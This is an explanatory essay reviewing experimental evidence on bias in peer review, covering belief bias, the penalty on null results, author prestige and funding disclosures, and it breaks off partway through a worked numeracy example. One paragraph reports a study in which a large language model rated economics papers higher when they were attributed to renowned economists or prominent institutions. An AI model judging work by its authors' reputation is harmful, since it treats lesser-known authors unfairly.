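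They tested this with 54 students at the University of Michigan, whose opinions they had recorded four to six weeks earlier. Each student read 14 arguments, one for and one against on each of seven issues, such as abortion and the death penalty. Each argument had one premise and a conclusion. A computer timed the students' reading. The instructions stressed that they should judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with it.

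On five of the seven issues, students rated unwelcome arguments much lower than welcome ones, often about half as strong. On these issues, they also spent significantly longer reading the unwelcome arguments and later wrote more objections to those conclusions. Some objections repeated the same point in different words, although students had been instructed to list distinct thoughts.

The other two issues, random alcohol checks for drivers and the death sentence for young murderers, showed no such pattern. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these issues. If they are right, the effect should be stronger among people who know a subject well, such as expert reviewers.

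Longer scrutiny can distort a review even if every criticism in it is correct. Suppose the hacking report from the earlier example contains six real flaws, and Martin has a one-in-three chance of spotting each in an hour's reading. If he likes the conclusion and stops after an hour, he'll find two on average. If he dislikes it and reads for a second hour, with the same chance of spotting each remaining flaw, the average rises to 3.3. An editor who checked his criticisms would find them all sound, but a colleague who only compared the lengths of the two lists would conclude that the report with the longer list was worse.

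This also explains why telling reviewers to be fair may not help much. Martin could sincerely apply the same standard to every flaw he notices and still stop looking for flaws sooner when he is satisfied.

Mahoney's accidental error is the most direct evidence that this explanation applies to experts, with all the weaknesses described above. The explanation fits Koehler's graduate students less well. According to *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, the differences in their ratings didn't come from harsher critiques of the studies they disagreed with. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they agree with its findings, and become sceptical when they don't. The written comments in his ESP study are also hard to explain by hostile scrutiny alone. Ersby reports that most comments were negative, and that the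 better experiment didn't get significantly fewer negative comments than the worse one. Ersby suggests that some sceptics gave a low mark and then couldn't justify it in detail.

A reviewer may give a paper a low rating because they searched longer and found more flaws, or because they trusted the paper less where it left something unsaid. Longer searching should increase the number of planted errors that reviewers report, while lower trust could change their ratings without changing that number.

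Students may have searched for objections because they wanted the argument to be wrong or because they thought it was, and the reading times can't distinguish between the two. Edwards and Smith leave this open, and their model doesn't include a motive. In a second experiment, they chose 85 students at Brown University with similar scores on a test of facts about the death penalty, and compared those who felt strongly about it with those who didn't. Students with strong feelings found unwelcome arguments especially weak. This hints that emotion has an effect beyond that of knowledge, but the test of whether feelings increased the bias fell slightly short of significance.

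They also describe a study by Kunda in which participants read an argument that caffeine contributes to a disease they were told occurs only in women. Women found the argument weaker than men did. Few participants are likely to have had a settled opinion about the disease, so a wish not to be at risk is a better explanation than prior belief. However, these were ordinary readers with a personal stake, and a referee's stake in a result is usually less direct.

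### How the early findings have held up

More recent studies have found the same general pattern, but they don't supply a reliable figure for how strongly it affects expert reviewers.

Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, asked both groups to evaluate hypothetical studies that differed in design and strength of results. People's beliefs about a hypothesis influenced their evaluations, particularly among the psychological scientists. Everyone could recognise weak results in a correlational study, but only graduate students and faculty recognised them in an experiment. Expertise seems to have helped people recognise weak evidence without reducing the influence of their own beliefs. The work is a conference poster whose abstract gives no effect sizes or sample sizes, so it supports the direction of the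 early findings more than their magnitude.

The scientists' greater responsiveness isn't obviously a fault, either. They presumably knew more about the hypotheses than the undergraduates did, and a well-informed belief should influence some judgements more than a hunch should.

Studies of people who aren't expert reviewers are larger or identify the cause more precisely. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 participants to predict a study's findings before reading a report of it. Those whose predictions came true rated the methods more highly and found the results more important, more interesting and more obvious. Agreement therefore doesn't improve a reader's opinion in every way that matters to a journal, since an editor looking for novelty might reject a paper for being obvious.

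*Of preferences and priors* reports four studies with 4,010 participants in total. Some participants judged the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its results, which gave a baseline for comparison with those who judged it afterwards. Mahoney attempted the same comparison with his 14 referees who saw no results, but these studies had far more people. The researchers also measured separately what participants wanted to be true and what they already believed, and found that each biased the evaluations independently of the other. If the same holds for experts, reviewers can misjudge a result because of a prior belief even when they have no stake in it, or because of what they want to be true even when they are open-minded. But the participants were political partisans, who may care more about their side winning than referees care about the results of most papers.

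Lord, Ross and Lepper reported that reading the two conflicting studies made students' opinions on the death penalty more extreme, but work the psychologist Stephanie Anglin published in 2019 suggested otherwise. According to Hobart and William Smith Colleges, people in her research shifted their beliefs in response to the evidence, which surprised her so much that she checked whether she had coded the data wrongly. She came to suspect that earlier researchers had shown people too little evidence to change anyone's mind. A later replication and extension of her work also challenged the older view.

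Her result is about what people believe after reading the evidence, while Mahoney and Koehler asked how good people thought the evidence was. Reviewers can rate a study unfairly and still be swayed by it. For example, a behaviourist might rate the contrary puzzle study two points too low and still finish reading it a little less sure that prizes are harmless.

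## Positive results and null results

Someone who knows little about antibiotics in surgery may still think more highly of a trial that found one treatment superior than of a trial that found no difference. This preference for positive results should affect every reviewer's judgment in the same direction, including those who expected the study to find no difference.

Reviewers who favour results they expected can easily appear to favour positive results, because researchers usually test treatments they have some reason to think will work, and reviewers often share that expectation. Suppose 80 of every 100 reviewers expect a drug to work, the other 20 expect it not to, and each adds one point to any study that matches their expectation but nothing for a positive result as such. The positive version of a study would then gain 0.8 points on average and the null version 0.2, so an experimenter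 would see a gap of 0.6 points in favour of positive results.

Mahoney avoided this confusion by comparing two positive results that pointed in opposite directions, but that comparison can't show how reviewers treat a null result. In Koehler's ESP study, the sceptics preferred the null report, so agreement with a reviewer's beliefs can outweigh any general preference for positive results. The experiments below are larger, but none recorded what reviewers believed beforehand.

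### An antibiotics trial at two journals

Emerson and colleagues (2010) ran the best-known experiment on this preference. They invented a trial of antibiotics for preventing infections after joint replacement or spine surgery. All the patients received a dose before the operation, and a random half received antibiotics for 24 hours afterwards. One regimen led to fewer infections in one version of the manuscript, while the two regimens did equally well in the other. The versions were otherwise identical, including five planted errors.

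According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the surgeon Seth Leopold, who presented the results, had picked a question that doctors disagreed on and whose answer would be equally likely to affect patient care either way. A reviewer therefore couldn't easily dismiss the no-difference version as useless. The invented trial was also large enough to make a finding of no difference informative, with 3,308 patients according to the team's summary in the Peer Review Congress' *2009 Abstracts* (2009).

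The team randomly assigned 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals to one version or the other, and 210 returned reviews. The reviewers knew that a test manuscript might arrive during the year and could opt out, but nobody told them which manuscript it was or what the study was about.

The positive version received a recommendation to publish from 97.3% of its reviewers, compared with 80.0% for the no-difference version. Reviewers were therefore about seven times as likely to withhold a recommendation from the no-difference version. They also gave its methods section a lower average score (7.53 against 8.24), although the two methods sections were identical.

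Reviewers of the no-difference version found an average of 0.85 errors out of five, and reviewers of the positive version found 0.41. This difference is what one would expect if people read a disappointing paper more critically. It is much better evidence for that than Mahoney's single typing mistake, because the team planted the errors on purpose and had about eight times as many reviewers. Some of the gap may still come from which errors reviewers chose to report, since a reviewer who has decided against a paper needs reasons to give the editor.

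The summary also gives the recommendations for each journal separately, based on 209 reviewers:

| Journal | Positive version | No-difference version | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* | 98% | 71% | 20.4 (2.6 to 161.7) |
| *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* | 97% | 90% | 3.4 (0.6 to 18.2) |

The team concluded in this summary that the bias was present at the first journal but not at the second. The results don't support that conclusion, because although the gap at the second journal wasn't statistically significant, the confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 18, so a large bias there remains possible.

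Whether the journals differ depends on the scale. The gap was 27 percentage points at one journal and 7 at the other, and the 20-point difference is roughly two and a half standard errors. On the odds scale, chance could easily produce the difference between the two ratios (p is about 0.19, calculated from the printed intervals). The odds ratio for the first journal is very unstable because all but one of its 55 reviewers (98%) recommended the positive paper.

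If the difference is real, reviewers' suspicion might explain part of it. In a news report reposted by the blog GreenTechSupport, Leopold points out that the second journal tells reviewers how many others have been assigned to a paper. A reviewer who learns they are the ninth, for example, may well guess that something unusual is happening and take more care to be fair. That would make the first journal the better guide to ordinary reviewing.

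However, among 855 manuscripts actually submitted to the first journal, editors accepted 23.0% of those without a positive finding and 21.3% of those with one. The 17-point gap in reviewers' recommendations may therefore not lead to an equal gap in what gets published. These figures don't refute the experiment, since researchers may submit only their best null studies and editors may correct for their reviewers' preferences.

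Emerson's team also can't rule out an agreement effect. Doctors as a whole disagreed about the two regimens, but the reviewers at these journals may have already favored the one that did better in the positive version.

### A dummy abstract at a psychology conference

Elson, Huff and Utz (2020) found a weaker preference in an experiment reported in *Metascience on Peer Review*. While organising a psychology conference in 2015, they added an invented abstract to the real submissions. Each of 127 reviewers saw one of four versions, which presented the study as original or a replication and its main result as significant or not.

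The blogger Neuroskeptic reports in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that the version with the significant result scored roughly one point higher on a ten-point scale of overall recommendation (p = 0.039). Originality made no detectable difference. Elson and colleagues called the bias small because it probably wouldn't have changed the conference's acceptance rates much. But that p-value implies a 95% interval from just above zero to about two points, so the true effect could be negligible or quite large.

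The setting could have exaggerated or masked any bias against null results. The abstracts were limited to 300 words, so reviewers had little besides the result to judge. But the organisers were keen on open science, and many of the reviewers probably knew that journals neglect null results. The keynote speaker was Neuroskeptic, who had written about this problem for years. A single overall score also can't show whether reviewers thought the study was worse or only that it would make a less interesting talk.

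### The null result penalty

In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) asked economists several questions about each study. They invited 14,087 researchers at 200 leading institutions, and 480 completed the survey. About a quarter of the respondents were doctoral students, and about a fifth were current editors or associate editors of a journal.

Each economist read four short descriptions of invented studies. In one, a random half of 1,188 school leavers from poor families received $8,000, and the researchers measured how many went on to complete a degree. The grant raised the completion rate by 1.1 percentage points in the null version and by 6.6 points in the significant version. The standard error was 2.9 points in both, so the two estimates were equally precise.

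The economists estimated the chance that a named journal would publish the study. Half also rated its quality, and the other half rated its importance. They also guessed how other researchers would rate it.

In an experiment by Chopra and colleagues, researchers thought a study with a null result had a 14.1 percentage point lower chance of publication than one with a significant result (95% interval 11.9 to 16.2), a reduction of about a quarter. They rated its quality 0.37 standard deviations lower, enough to move a middling study to about the 35th percentile, and its importance 0.33 standard deviations lower. Editors and much-cited researchers penalised null results about as much as doctoral students did, so inexperience doesn't explain the penalty. The penalty was also about the same size when Chopra and colleagues used only the first description each person read, before anyone could compare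 versions and guess the experiment's purpose.

The participants judged summaries a few sentences long, and they were only 3.4% of those invited. A referee with the full paper might judge differently.

Chopra and colleagues also varied what readers had reason to expect. A third of the descriptions included an expert forecast of a large effect, another third included an expert forecast of an effect close to zero, and the rest had no forecast.

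The penalty did not shrink or reverse when the experts had predicted a null result. It should have done so if economists only disliked results that contradicted expectations. Compared with no forecast, a forecast of a null result made the penalty on the chance of publication 1.9 points larger (interval from 6.7 points larger to 3.0 points smaller), and a forecast of a large effect made it 6.3 points larger (interval 1.1 to 11.4). Expectations therefore seem to matter, but they don't account for most of the penalty. The difference between the two forecasts was only marginally significant (p = 0.073), and a forecast by other people is an imperfect substitute for what the economists themselves believed.

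### Why reviewers mark null results down

Reviewers can reasonably value some null results less. A trial of 30 patients that finds no difference between two drugs may have been too small to detect one. Emerson's team removed this reason by inventing a very large trial, and Chopra and colleagues did so by keeping the standard error the same for positive and null results.

One could still object that the null studies in the survey did not settle their question. With a standard error of 2.9, an estimate of 1.1 is compatible with anything from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 6.8, so the $8,000 grant might be useless or very effective. The significant version, with a range of 0.9 to 12.3, at least indicates that the grant helps. A reader could therefore fairly call it more important, although its quality is no higher.

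But null results can also be more informative. Suppose a reader starts from the experts' high forecast for the grant, a gain of 5.7 points, and treats the standard deviation of their predictions, 3.2 points, as the uncertainty in that forecast. If the reader weights the forecast and the study by their precision, the null result lowers the estimate to 3.2 points, while the significant result raises it only to 6.2, so the null result moves the estimate five times as far. Yet across the studies, a high forecast made the economists most pessimistic about a null result's chances of publication.

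Readers might instead take an unexpected null result as a sign of hidden sloppiness, such as confusing instructions to participants. Chopra and colleagues show that this inference is rational for someone who thought an effect was more likely than not. If readers reason this way, a forecast of no effect should reduce the penalty on quality. The penalty was slightly larger, if anything, but the estimate is too noisy to settle the question.

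For a sharper test, they asked 95 graduate students and early-career researchers to rate how precisely each study had estimated its main result. The participants rated null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise, although the precision was the same. The descriptions gave the standard error, so hidden sloppiness in the studies can't easily explain the lower ratings. However, some participants may have judged precision relative to the size of the estimate, which would make the null result less precise. A standard error of 2.9 is more than twice an estimate of 1.1 but less than half of an estimate of 6.6.

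Reviewers may also mark null results down because they expect editors to reject them. This expectation would directly affect the economists' estimates of publication chances, and it can affect a reviewer's recommendation to an editor too. It explains the economists' own quality ratings less well, because they evidently distinguished quality from publication chances. They gave papers by doctoral students a 4.6 point lower chance of publication than papers by professors but rated their quality about the same, whereas they rated null results lower on both. They expected other researchers to judge the quality of null results slightly more harshly than they did themselves (a reduction of 0.46 standard deviations, against 0.37), so some may have overestimated how much their colleagues dislike null results.

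Reviewers' guesses about the editor's taste also don't easily explain the methods scores and error counts in Emerson's experiment. As Leopold argued, a reviewer who finds a paper too dull to publish has no reason to grade its methods lower. The explanation is still possible, since a reviewer who has already decided on rejection may adjust the other scores to match.

That leaves the possibility that people judge how well someone did something by how it turned out. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey's classic 1988 experiments on it concerned medical decisions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of one of them, also mentions evidence that basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gives them almost no information. A reviewer may similarly treat a null result as a failed study.

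This fits both the lower ratings for identical methods and what happened when Chopra and colleagues varied how they reported uncertainty. Half of the economists saw standard errors and the other half saw p-values, which make it more obvious whether a result is significant. A reader can calculate either number from the other and the estimate. But the penalty on quality works out at roughly half a standard deviation among those who saw p-values and a fifth among those who saw standard errors, while the penalty on importance hardly changed. Chopra and colleagues suggest that journals report standard errors instead of p-values, or decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows its results.

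## Authors, institutions and funders

*Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, one of the two journals in Emerson's antibiotics experiment, later tested its reviewers again. This time every reviewer read the same result, and the only difference was whether they could see the authors' names.

### A famous name on the paper

Okike and colleagues (2016) wrote a fake manuscript about communication and safety during surgery and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) reports that they put five subtle errors in it. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that the journal had told potential reviewers that a study would take place in the coming year and let them opt out. The journal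 sent the manuscript to 256 of them, and 119 completed a review, 62 with the names shown and 57 with them hidden. About half of the journal's real authors choose to hide their names, so a paper without names wouldn't have looked odd.

Of the reviewers who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't. With so few reviewers, the true gap could be from about 4 to 33 percentage points. Those who saw the names also rated the methods higher, although both groups had read the same methods. But the two groups found about the same number of planted errors.

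Emerson's reviewers found twice as many errors in the version they liked less, which suggests they searched it harder for faults. Okike's result fits better with a difference in trust, but the evidence is modest, because reviewers find so few planted errors that an experiment of this size could easily miss a difference in the number found.

Okike's team compared showing reviewers famous authors' names with showing no names, so their experiment can't show how reviewers treat unknown authors. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested both famous and unknown names in *Nobel and novice*. They used a paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith, whose work had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Smith and Inoua worked at the same institute, so the institution's reputation was the same whichever name reviewers saw. Nobody had posted the paper online, and reviewers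 couldn't find a withheld name by searching for the title.

The invitations themselves were part of the experiment. Among researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. To keep this self-selection from distorting the ratings, the main comparison used only people who had accepted an invitation without a name. These reviewers then received the manuscript in one of three versions:

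| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 58.8% |

This is a very large source effect. Nearly two-thirds of reviewers would have rejected the paper under one co-author's name, and fewer than a quarter under the other's. The journal eventually publishes 93% of papers that pass the first round.

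Smith's name raised the ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the information was new. Inoua's name significantly lowered them on three. The names influenced reviewers with many citations as much as those with few.

Huber and colleagues think that reviewers knew Smith's earlier work and automatically assumed that this paper was good too, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. The reviewers are less likely to have been doing a friend a favour, since few of them can have known him personally. They also could not win his gratitude, because he would never learn who wrote which review.

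The unknown author's disadvantage may be smaller in practice. Reviewers who agreed to review after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were milder than those who first saw it on the manuscript. When the researchers included this self-selection, Smith's advantage remained. Inoua still did worse than an anonymous author, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The experiment used one paper and the names of two people. About half of the reviewers who saw no name rejected the paper, so it was a borderline case, and a name could shift the verdict substantially in either direction. Some reviewers may also have reacted to the nationality or ethnicity that Inoua's name suggested, rather than to his being unknown.

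### Names at a real conference

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied how much names matter across ordinary submissions, which a single manuscript can't show. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* covers 500 papers submitted to a conference on web search and data mining. A random half of the 242 reviewers saw the authors' names and institutions.

An author counted as famous after publishing at least 100 papers, including three or more at earlier meetings of this conference. A famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable score from an open reviewer by an estimated 1.63, relative to the odds predicted from the blinded scores. The estimates were 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company. For a paper that otherwise had a 25% chance of a favourable score, a famous author would raise the chance to about 35%, and a top company to about 41%.

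On average, however, the open reviewers were no more generous than the blinded ones. Their mean scores were −2.07 and −1.90 respectively, on a scale from −6 to 6, a small difference that could easily be chance. If the names had an effect, they changed which papers did well. A conference has a limited number of places, so accepting a paper because its author is famous means rejecting another.

Stelmakh and colleagues showed that the statistical test behind these odds can indicate favouritism where none exists. The way the conference assigned papers is another problem. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw authors' names made about a fifth fewer bids and leaned slightly towards top universities and companies. Tomkins and colleagues point out that an open reviewer might have bid for a paper because they knew the author's earlier work, while a blinded reviewer chose the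 same paper for its topic. The open reviewer may therefore have already liked that kind of work more. Stelmakh and colleagues add that such bidding can create false signs of bias even when every reviewer scores fairly.

The conference evidence is therefore weaker than that from Okike and Huber, who randomised what reviewers saw on a fixed manuscript and so didn't need to estimate its quality. Still, the conference organisers switched to hiding all names in 2018.

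Authors' names may also make reviewers agree with one another more. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports a study of the change from open to blinded review. Reviewers' ratings of the same paper varied more once the names were hidden, as one would expect if reviewers had been relying on the same reputations. An editor who sees three similar reviews of a famous author's paper may take them for independent judgements of its content, when some of the agreement comes from the name.

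### Weaker and less certain effects

Other experiments have found that institutions matter much less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, varying the scientific status of the authors' country and the prestige of their university. They found only weak evidence that either mattered. A university is a much vaguer signal than a Nobel Prize, since every large university employs some careless researchers. The scientists were also answering a survey, so their ratings did not affect anyone's publication.

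Rebecca Blank's experiment at the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 papers to open or blinded review. As Tomkins and colleagues summarise it, authors from middle-ranking institutions did better when referees knew who they were, while those from the top and bottom institutions did about as well under either system. *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 review of the evidence, describes such biases as highly sensitive to context. It also cites a comparison at a medical conference where open review favoured abstracts from prestigious American institutions and English-speaking countries.

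The Living Library's *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* describes an analysis of 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals after the publisher began encouraging authors to hide their names. More prestigious first authors were less likely to hide their names. They may have expected their names to help, or they may have thought anonymity was pointless because everyone in their field would recognise the work.

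Peters and Ceci resubmitted published papers under invented names. Their study is often treated as the classic demonstration of prestige bias, but it had no control group. Referees who rejected the papers often cited serious flaws in the methods, and they might have found the same flaws under the original names.

Two studies that Tomkins and colleagues cite give a rough idea of what a control group might have shown. The machine learning conference NIPS sent some papers through two parallel reviews, and the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38–64% of the papers chosen by the first. If each of Peters and Ceci's nine papers had a chance of acceptance in that range, between 0.2% and 9% of such experiments would produce eight or more rejections by chance. But Rothwell and Martyn found that reviewers in the setting they studied agreed no more often than they would by chance.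 If psychology referees were that inconsistent, a published paper would be no more likely to be accepted than a new one, and eight or more rejections would be unremarkable. The invented names and institutions probably reduced the papers' chances of acceptance, but nobody can say by how much.

Names can also influence a language model's ratings. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues had a large language model evaluate economics papers and varied the authors' reputations and institutions. The model distinguished stronger papers from weaker ones, but it also rated papers higher when they were attributed to renowned economists or prominent institutions. Replacing a referee with a language model therefore wouldn't by itself remove source effects, though the study provides no evidence about human experts.

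### Economists and their schools of thought

A name can identify someone's intellectual camp as well as their standing. In *Who Said or What Said?* (2023), Javdani and Chang tested whether this affects how economists judge a statement. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 short statements on economic topics. The researchers randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, attributed it to a less mainstream one, or left it unattributed. Participants didn't know that some of the attributions were false.

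Agreement with a statement was about 7% lower on average when it was attributed to an economist outside the mainstream rather than a mainstream one. Agreement also fell when the mainstream name was simply removed, which suggests that a respected mainstream name raised agreement and that the gap wasn't only a reaction against unorthodox economists.

The economists didn't think they worked this way. When asked, 82% said that one should judge a statement only by its content.

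However, a name can change what a statement means. One of the statements criticised pseudo-mathematical methods in economics. John Maynard Keynes wrote it, but some participants saw it attributed to Kenneth Arrow, who was famous for mathematical proofs. It sounds like an expert's warning against bad mathematics when attributed to Arrow, but can sound like an attack on mathematical economics in general when attributed to Keynes. An economist might agree with one of these claims and reject the other without caring who made them.

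The psychologist Solomon Asch made this objection in 1948 to an older experiment, in which people read that "a little rebellion" now and then is a good thing. They agreed more when the line was attributed to Thomas Jefferson than to Lenin. Asch found that readers took "rebellion" to mean something like peaceful agitation when they thought Jefferson had written it, and bloody revolution when they thought Lenin had.

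Javdani and Chang consider a related defence, that the name is useful information about whether a statement is true. They argue that if economists used the name that way, removing it would make them less confident in their answers, and specialists in the topic would rely on it less than others. Neither happened, but the name's effect did vary with participants' politics. Javdani and Chang conclude that ideology or deference to authority biased the answers. Their tests are evidence against the idea that names merely supply information, but they don't rule out Asch's objection. A reader can be just as confident in one interpretation of a sentence as in another, and readers with different politics may interpret it differently.

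This problem is smaller in the Okike and Huber studies, because a full manuscript explains what its authors mean. Javdani and Chang also measured whether economists agreed with claims, not how they judged the evidence for them. Their experiment shows that experts can be influenced by a source while sincerely believing they ignore it, but it doesn't show that the same economists would misjudge a data set.

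### When a company paid for the trial

Source effects can also work against powerful organisations. At the web search conference, papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook had the biggest estimated advantage. Readers in that field associate a company's name with skilled engineers and plenty of data, but readers of a company's drug trial also know that the sponsor will make money if the drug looks good.

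In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested whether a clinical trial's stated funder affects how doctors judge it. They invented three drugs and wrote trial abstracts for each at three levels of rigour, which differed in features such as randomisation, sample size and dropout rate. Each abstract named a large drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding, which gave 27 combinations. Each of 269 specialists in internal medicine read three abstracts that together covered all three levels of rigour and all three funding conditions.

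The physicians recognised good methods. The odds that they would be more willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a high-rigour trial as after a medium-rigour one. Compared with not mentioning funding, naming a drug company as the funder lowered the odds of a higher rating for the trial's rigour (odds ratio 0.63), confidence in its results (0.71) and willingness to prescribe (0.68). The odds of greater willingness to prescribe were about half as high when the funder was a drug company as when it was the NIH.

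The penalty for company funding was similar at every level of rigour, Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012). Because the abstracts described each trial's design, physicians weren't merely using the funder's name to guess whether the design was bad. Rigour still affected their judgements more than funding did. If the two effects multiply, a rigorous company trial had about 1.6 times the odds of a medium-rigour NIH trial (3.07 × 0.52).

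These physicians knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Each also saw trials with different funders side by side. Some may have rated the company-funded trials lower because they thought a careful doctor should.

Later experiments are less clear. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* gave 354 French general practitioners abstracts of real company-funded trials, with or without a statement of the funding. It found no evidence of a large effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions, but it was designed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. By the usual conversion, Kesselheim's effect on confidence was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and an experiment with 118 doctors per group would detect that less than a third of the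 time. Many of the doctors may also have assumed company funding even when the abstract didn't mention it.

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports that Dutch psychiatrists also rated a trial of an invented antipsychotic about the same whether or not they saw that industry had funded it. Their stated attitudes to drug companies suggested that they distrusted the industry and would rate the trial lower when they saw the funding. The economists had also acted differently from what they said, claiming to ignore sources but being influenced by them. The psychiatrists read the abstract more critically when it reported a positive outcome, the opposite of the preference that Emerson found. Perhaps a very positive result for a new antipsychotic made them suspicious even without a funding disclosure.

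The readers in all three experiments were practising doctors who saw only abstracts. The closest test with journal reviewers is the 2019 trial by John and colleagues, in which average quality ratings were almost identical with and without conflict-of-interest disclosures. Disclosures may matter less to someone who has the whole paper and has to write a detailed report on it. Commercial interests can lower experts' ratings, but the evidence that they usually do is weaker than the evidence that a very famous name raises them.

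### Is it reasonable to discount industry trials?

The result worried Kesselheim's team, who thought that a trial's rigour, not its funding, should mainly determine its credibility (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in an accompanying editorial that doctors should rely on the quality of the information in the full report. If doctors distrust even excellent company trials, they may be slow to prescribe effective drugs, and companies gain less from funding careful research.

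The opposing view in NEJM's post is that neither an abstract nor an eight-page article can describe all the decisions behind a trial. A company might compare its drug with a weak rival, replace the planned outcome with one that turned out better, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It can do any of this and still publish a large, randomised, blinded trial.

Even a faultless trial can deserve less trust if its sponsor publishes only favourable results. Suppose a drug is exactly as good as its rival, so that each trial has a 50% chance of favouring it. If a university runs one trial and publishes whatever it finds, readers have a 50% chance of seeing a favourable result. If a company runs three trials and publishes only the favourable ones, that chance rises to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). A favourable result from the company is weaker evidence that the drug is better, because readers would probably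 have seen one even if the drug were no better.

Kesselheim's physicians penalised rigorous and sloppy trials equally. That could make sense if the main danger is what is missing from the literature, because better randomisation and a larger sample don't reveal it. If the main danger were sloppy or manipulated work inside the trial, such as letting doctors choose which patients got the drug, strong safeguards should reduce the penalty.

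The lower ratings for rigour are harder to defend. Unpublished trials are a reason to doubt the drug, but they don't affect how well the trial being rated was designed. A physician might reply that an abstract describes only some of the methods and that the funder's name is a clue to the rest. The ratings can't show whether physicians reasoned this way or simply disliked drug companies.

Whether the doctors were right to be suspicious depends partly on how company trials turn out. *The relation between publication rate and financial conflict of interest*, by Kaestner, Edmiston and Prasad, summarises a Cochrane review of 75 papers, which found that industry-sponsored studies consistently had more favourable results and conclusions than other studies. The review also concluded that standard checks of trial quality didn't explain the difference, which supports the doctors who distrusted even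 rigorous trials. According to a PLOS blog post, however, the review doesn't define sponsorship precisely or assess how much support a company gave or what kind. A company that only supplies free pills is much less involved than one that designs the trial and analyses the data.

More recent trials show the same tendency. According to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*, 68% of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018 had industry funding, and these typically favoured the sponsor. The researchers said this didn't necessarily prove bias. A company has good reason to pay for large trials of drugs it already expects to work, and those drugs may really be better.

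Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided much of this problem. Different sponsors often test the same two psychiatric drugs against each other, so she could compare how a drug performed when its maker funded the trial and when someone else did. For example, ScienceBlog reports that Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, was more effective than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

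Those 17 trials prove little by themselves, since a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance about 12% of the time. But across the psychiatric trials she collected, Oostrom estimated that a drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. The trials' observable features didn't explain the difference, but publication bias explained an important part of it.

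Some discount for company funding is therefore reasonable, but these findings don't establish how large it should be. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* makes this point and warns against assuming that other funders have no conflicts. A university researcher with a public grant may also need a striking result to get another grant. The physicians in Kesselheim's study trusted NIH trials most, but no one has shown that the difference in their trust between NIH and industry trials matches the real difference in reliability.

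How much doctors should discount a company trial probably also depends on the trial. Oostrom suggests that preregistration, in which researchers publicly record a trial and its planned outcomes before it starts, may reduce the bias, since it makes unpublished trials and switched outcomes easier to spot. A doctor could then reasonably trust a preregistered company trial more than an unregistered one with the same design. Kesselheim and colleagues didn't vary registration, so their experiment can't show whether doctors do.

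## Group identity and skill with numbers

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far had training in how to judge evidence, yet results and names still influenced their judgments. Greater skill should reduce this bias if people treat unwelcome evidence unfairly because evidence is hard to weigh. But skill could also increase the bias, because people who are good at finding faults can more easily find them in evidence they want to reject.

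In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested these rival predictions on 1,111 American adults from the general public. They used nine short word problems to measure *numeracy*, the ability to work with numbers and the habit of thinking carefully about them. Each participant also had to interpret one small table.

### A table that is easy to misread

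Some participants read about a trial of a new skin cream. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, reused the figures:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

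Most people take one of two shortcuts. Some conclude that the cream works because about three times as many users got better (223) as got worse (75). But rashes often clear up by themselves, so this comparison is useless without the results for untreated patients. Others reach the same conclusion because more users than untreated patients got better (223 against 107), overlooking that more than twice as many patients used the cream as went without it.

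The correct method is to compare proportions:

With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 ≈ 74.8% got better

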